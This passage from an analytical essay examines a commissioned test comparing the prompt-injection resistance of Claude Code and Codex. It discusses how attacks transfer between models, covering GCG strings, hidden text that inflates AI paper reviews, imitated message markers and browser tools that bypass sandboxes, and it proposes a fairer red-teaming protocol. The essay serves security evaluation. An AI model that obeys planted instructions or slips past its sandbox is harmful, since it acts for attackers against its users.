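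The Trajectory Labs test avoids this problem because both products faced the same 72 tasks with the same browser tools and the same number of attempts. Anthropic had not seen the attacks, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had, so neither vendor could have tuned its product to them. The attackers had practised on a Claude model, Opus 4.7. If that made their attacks better suited to Claude, Anthropic's true lead is wider than the published 0% against 5.83%.

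That last step is weak because an attack can be new to two products and still be much harder for one of them to resist. Practising on Opus 4.7 could also have helped or hurt Anthropic.

### How the source model can tilt a comparison

Models from one company probably share some weaknesses because they share training methods and data. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found strong evidence of this using GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that pushes a model towards the attacker's goal and needs access to the model's internal weights. Strings made for the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded against it 61.3% of the time when tuned to a single task and 47.5% when tuned to work across tasks. They succeeded against three other Qwen models between 21.7% and 36.0% of the time. They mostly failed against other companies' models, where the highest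 success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If Claude models resembled each other this closely, choosing Opus 4.7 would have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage. But the test used only 20 pairs of tasks, and GCG exploits fine details of a model's internals, which outsiders cannot see in Claude. Attacks written in ordinary language seem to transfer more easily between different companies' models.

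*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often a task hijacked on one model was also hijacked on another. Tasks hijacked on GPT-5 were also hijacked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, reaching 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. For tasks hijacked on DeepSeek-R1, which was less resistant, the average was 39.1%. As in the Gray Swan replays, selection could explain part of this, but the source model's resistance seems to have mattered more than its vendor.

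An experiment on AI reviewers of scientific papers suggests why. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested text hidden in papers to raise their scores. Text tuned on GPT-5 raised GPT-5's own scores by 2.23 points and DeepSeek's by 2.72, whereas text tuned on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15. An attacker who tunes text on a resistant model has to keep improving it, but DeepSeek's average score was already 9.90 with the starting text, so the tuning ended after about one round and produced nothing stronger.

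The Gray Swan competition's results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 transferred best to Opus 4.5, but Sonnet is both in the same model family as Opus and the next most resistant model after it. Dziemian and colleagues also found that Claude and GPT models shared some weaknesses, including vulnerability to text that imitates the markers between messages.

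Developing the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, could also have helped Anthropic. The company receives the Gray Swan attacks that succeed against its models, so Opus 5 may have learned to resist the kind of text that works on Opus 4.7, even without having seen these 72 scenarios.

CAISI, the US government institute that helped design the Gray Swan competition, documented a similar problem with an earlier Claude model in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Claude models have improved a lot since then, so a jump of that size is unlikely today, but the example shows that a model that resists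 older attacks can still be seriously vulnerable to new ones.

Finally, a batch of attacks developed on Opus 4.7 leaves out those that work only on GPT models, which favours OpenAI, and those that work only on the newest Claude models, which favours Anthropic. The published figures don't show which omission is larger.

More testing could settle much of this. The easiest step would be to measure the missing success rate against Opus 4.7. If the attacks often beat Opus 4.7 and almost never beat its successors, Anthropic must have fixed either a general weakness or those particular tricks. Giving the same attackers a fixed amount of time to revise their text against Opus 5 would help distinguish the two. If their success rate stayed near zero, that would suggest general resistance, while a sharp rise would suggest that the model was trained only against those tricks.

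A second batch of attacks, developed on an older GPT model, would show how much an attack's success depends on the target being from the same model family. If it depends on this a lot, GPT-5.6 Sol should do worse on that batch than on the Claude batch. The Claude models can't improve on zero, but if they did worse on the GPT batch, that would suggest they had benefited from training against attacks on older Claude models.

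### An invented example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose testers develop 100 attacks on an older model from vendor A and another 100 on an older model from vendor B. In each batch, 60 attacks exploit weaknesses that all models share, and 40 exploit quirks of the source model's family. Of the attacks on shared weaknesses, 5% succeed against vendor A's product and 10% against vendor B's. Of the attacks on family quirks, 20% succeed against the product from the same family and none succeed against the other.

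On the first batch, product A's rate is (60 × 5% + 40 × 20%) ÷ 100, or 11%. The other rates follow in the same way:

| Source of the attacks (all numbers invented) | ASR, product A | ASR, product B | Product that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's older model | 11% | 6% | B |
| Vendor B's older model | 3% | 14% | A |
| Both batches combined | 7% | 10% | A |

The products are the same in every row, and only the source of the attacks changes. Combining the batches helps, but which product looks safer then depends on the share of attacks from each source. If more than about 69% of the attacks came from vendor A's older model, product B would look safer again.

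Now suppose vendor A trains its product until none of the 40 attacks on its own family works. Product A's rate on the first batch falls from 11% to 3%, and it looks safer in every row. It may still have weaknesses that neither batch would reveal, perhaps including some that the training introduced. The Trajectory Labs results could reflect this kind of training, or Claude models could be more resistant in general.

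A transferred rate measures a realistic danger, because someone who plants instructions in a popular software library can't know which agent will read them and may have tested them on only one. Against an attacker who had practised on Opus 4.7, Claude Code was the safer choice in the tested versions and settings. But a transferred rate doesn't measure how long a product would withstand someone who practises on it directly, as Rehberger did with auto mode, so ranking the vendors on that kind of resistance would require a different test.

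### Other differences in how the products were tested

It is unclear which models the difference in reasoning effort favoured, because thinking had opposite effects in Anthropic's coding and browser tests. In Gray Swan's replays, thinking helped slightly. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without it. Matching the effort labels would not have guaranteed equal effort, since each vendor defines its own levels. Gray Swan plans to test models both with and without thinking, which would be better here too.

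The release dates probably favoured Anthropic, because the results included the new Opus 5 but not the newer Auto-review, which may well have blocked more attacks. But leaving out Opus 5 would change little, since no attacks succeeded against the other two Claude models in auto mode either. A better reviewer also could not have changed the 19.03% rate in Full Access, where no reviewer runs.

Leaving out the vendors' own browser safeguards probably also made the gap look larger. Claude Code's rate was already zero in auto mode, so further protection could have lowered only Codex's rate. The size of this effect is unknown.

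The permission modes were not equivalent either. Attacks through the browser tools bypassed the sandbox that Codex relies on, whereas Claude Code's action classifier may still have reviewed calls to those tools. Codex might have done better in a test where attackers tried to send files out through shell commands.

Although task completion figures are missing, unfinished tasks alone are unlikely to explain the difference between Sol and the Claude models. In AutoRedClaw, accounting for task completion changed which product looked better on one set of cases, but the gap there was small. In this comparison, attacks in the unrestricted modes succeeded about 210 times as often against Sol as against the Claude models. For unfinished tasks alone to explain this, the Claude models would have had to reach the planted text only about once for every 200 times that Sol did. That might happen with a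 model that could barely start its tasks, but these models are far more capable. Completion figures are still needed to compare usefulness.

### Commercial interests

Anthropic commissioned the test, published the results and competes with OpenAI. Its announcement discloses the commission and several limits of the test, but not who chose the reasoning levels, the source model or the browser tools.

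Anthropic might have kept an unfavourable result private, but selective publication alone is very unlikely to explain the gap in the unrestricted modes. If the products were equally vulnerable, a result at least as favourable to Claude as even the cautious split of 14 scenarios to two would occur only about once in 480 tests, so Anthropic would probably have needed to run hundreds of tests and publish only the best one. Design choices are a more plausible source of bias, because a single choice that favours Claude can affect every run.

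Trajectory Labs may have other business with the vendors, but no public source identifies any. In a late 2025 advertisement, *AI Red Teamer (Contract)*, it sought people to attack an unreleased product from an unnamed "frontier AI lab". A later listing on Effective Altruism's job board mentions building safety tests, training environments and model-training data. Neither names Anthropic or OpenAI as a customer. A Toronto nonprofit also called Trajectory Labs runs a shared office with funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but no public source connects it to the tester.

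Trajectory Labs' training business could have biased the results even if the firm had no wish to please its client. If it had sold injection training environments to one of the vendors, that vendor's models might have learned to recognise the firm's style of attack. The 72 scenarios could then be easier for that vendor even if they were held out. Trajectory Labs could settle this by disclosing whether it had supplied either company with such environments.

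Gray Swan, the main alternative tester, has better-documented ties to vendors. Forbes' Bosnian-language profile *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among its customers. Zico Kolter, a co-founder, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Yet Claude models did better than OpenAI's on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, so the OpenAI tie has not obviously influenced the results. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored the paper on Gray Swan's competition, which gave competing vendors a chance to object to the method.

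Gray Swan now separates some of its work from these customers. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks. The company funds its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Nvidia, which develops AI models as well as chips, helped create 12 of the benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an Nvidia model had the worst result on prompt injection, with attackers achieving a 94.3% success rate within 15 attacks.

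Rankings can also change quickly. In the tracker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. In the competition about a year earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of 13 models. Some of the improvement may again depend on which models the attackers had practised on. The Trajectory Labs test did not include Google, so it could not have identified the safest vendor, however well it was designed.

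### A fairer protocol

The most important change would be to let attackers practise on each product, with the same budget for each. CAISI's experiment is a useful model. Its attackers developed their attack text on a random sample of tasks, then tested it on tasks they had set aside. This measures adaptive attacks without rewarding text that works only on the practice tasks. CAISI also found that the attacks worked in three other simulated settings, so they did not depend on details of the first.

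A budget can limit attempts, hours of skilled work or computing costs, and ideally it limits all three. Even then, equal numbers of attacks may not cover the same range of techniques. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained two copies of a small model, each on successful attacks from a different automated tool. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. In its worst result on new attacks, the copy trained on the larger set was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

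The sample was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute it partly to tools that reuse one trick with different wording. Such a tool could make thousands of attempts against one product but try very few techniques. Sorting the attacks by technique, as the researchers did, would show whether both products had faced a similar variety.

Transferred attacks would still be worth including. They should come from at least one older model of each vendor and one fairly resistant model from an unrelated company, and the tester should report the results for each batch separately.

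Each vendor should approve the settings for its own product before testing, without seeing the scenarios. The tester could then run both the default configuration and the one the vendor recommends for untrusted material. This would prevent later arguments about reasoning effort or missing safeguards. Vendors could also delay the test by withholding approval, or refuse to take part, so the tester needs the right to continue with the public defaults.

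A written plan, published before the first run, would fix the products, versions, definition of success and method of analysis. It would also commit the client to publishing the results, whatever they were. The tester could still correct mistakes in the plan if it disclosed each change.

Testing more scenarios with fewer repeats would yield more information from the same number of runs. If *ρ*, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.3, Trajectory Labs' 720 runs gave about as much information as 195 independent attempts. The same number of runs spread over 240 scenarios, three per scenario, would give as much as 450. Computing costs would stay about the same, but the testers would have to write more than three times as many scenarios.

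The full table of results should be public, even if the attacks are not. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page shows that this is practical. It presents results for 29 agents on 1,081 test items, with 74% of the agent-item combinations filled in. CAISI also recommends reporting results separately for each harmful goal, because an average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as running malicious software. In CAISI's own test of five goals, the average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, and attacks succeeded much more often for some goals than for others.

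Even with a well-designed protocol, a tester would need about 92,000 independent cases for each model to reliably distinguish a rate of 2.3% from one of 2.5%. Placing products with such similar rates in the same group would be more honest than ranking one above the other.

### Neutral testers and the cost of secrecy

CAISI and UK AISI are the obvious candidates to hold the attacks and run the test, since they already have the full data from the Gray Swan competition. Both also agreed to help judge an earlier challenge, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (Gray Swan, 2025). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* supports "comparative security benchmarking" as a way to inform users about the risks of different models. CAISI has compared models itself, and found those of the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading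 American ones.

Neither institute appears to have published a comparison of finished coding agents with their permission modes active, or a standard method for making one. The institutes are also not neutral in every comparison. A US government body has an interest in how American products compare with Chinese ones, although it has less obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Two institutes in different countries could check each other's results.

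Vendors could also share the cost of a test so that no single company controls it. Gray Swan's bug bounty against production harnesses is close to this, since Reflection and other AI developers are sponsoring it. But participants in a bounty choose their own targets, so the bounty would need a fixed budget for each product before its results could support a ranking.

Publishing the attacks would let vendors train on them and criminals use them, but keeping them private makes the test harder to reproduce and requires outsiders to trust the tester's scoring. The errors in Gray Swan's older benchmark show that even an experienced tester can get the scoring wrong. A sensible compromise would be to publish the environments and scoring programs immediately, let a second qualified team rerun the private attacks, and release old scenarios after vendors have had time to respond.

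Keeping the attacks secret also gets harder with each use, because every run on a hosted model sends the attack text to the vendor's servers, where the company might later find it and use it for training. A neutral body would need an agreement that forbids this, and some new scenarios for each retest. Retesting after every update would be too expensive, because coding agents can change several times a month. Quarterly tests, with an extra round after a major change to a model or permission mode, would be more realistic. Each ranking should include the date and versions it applies to.
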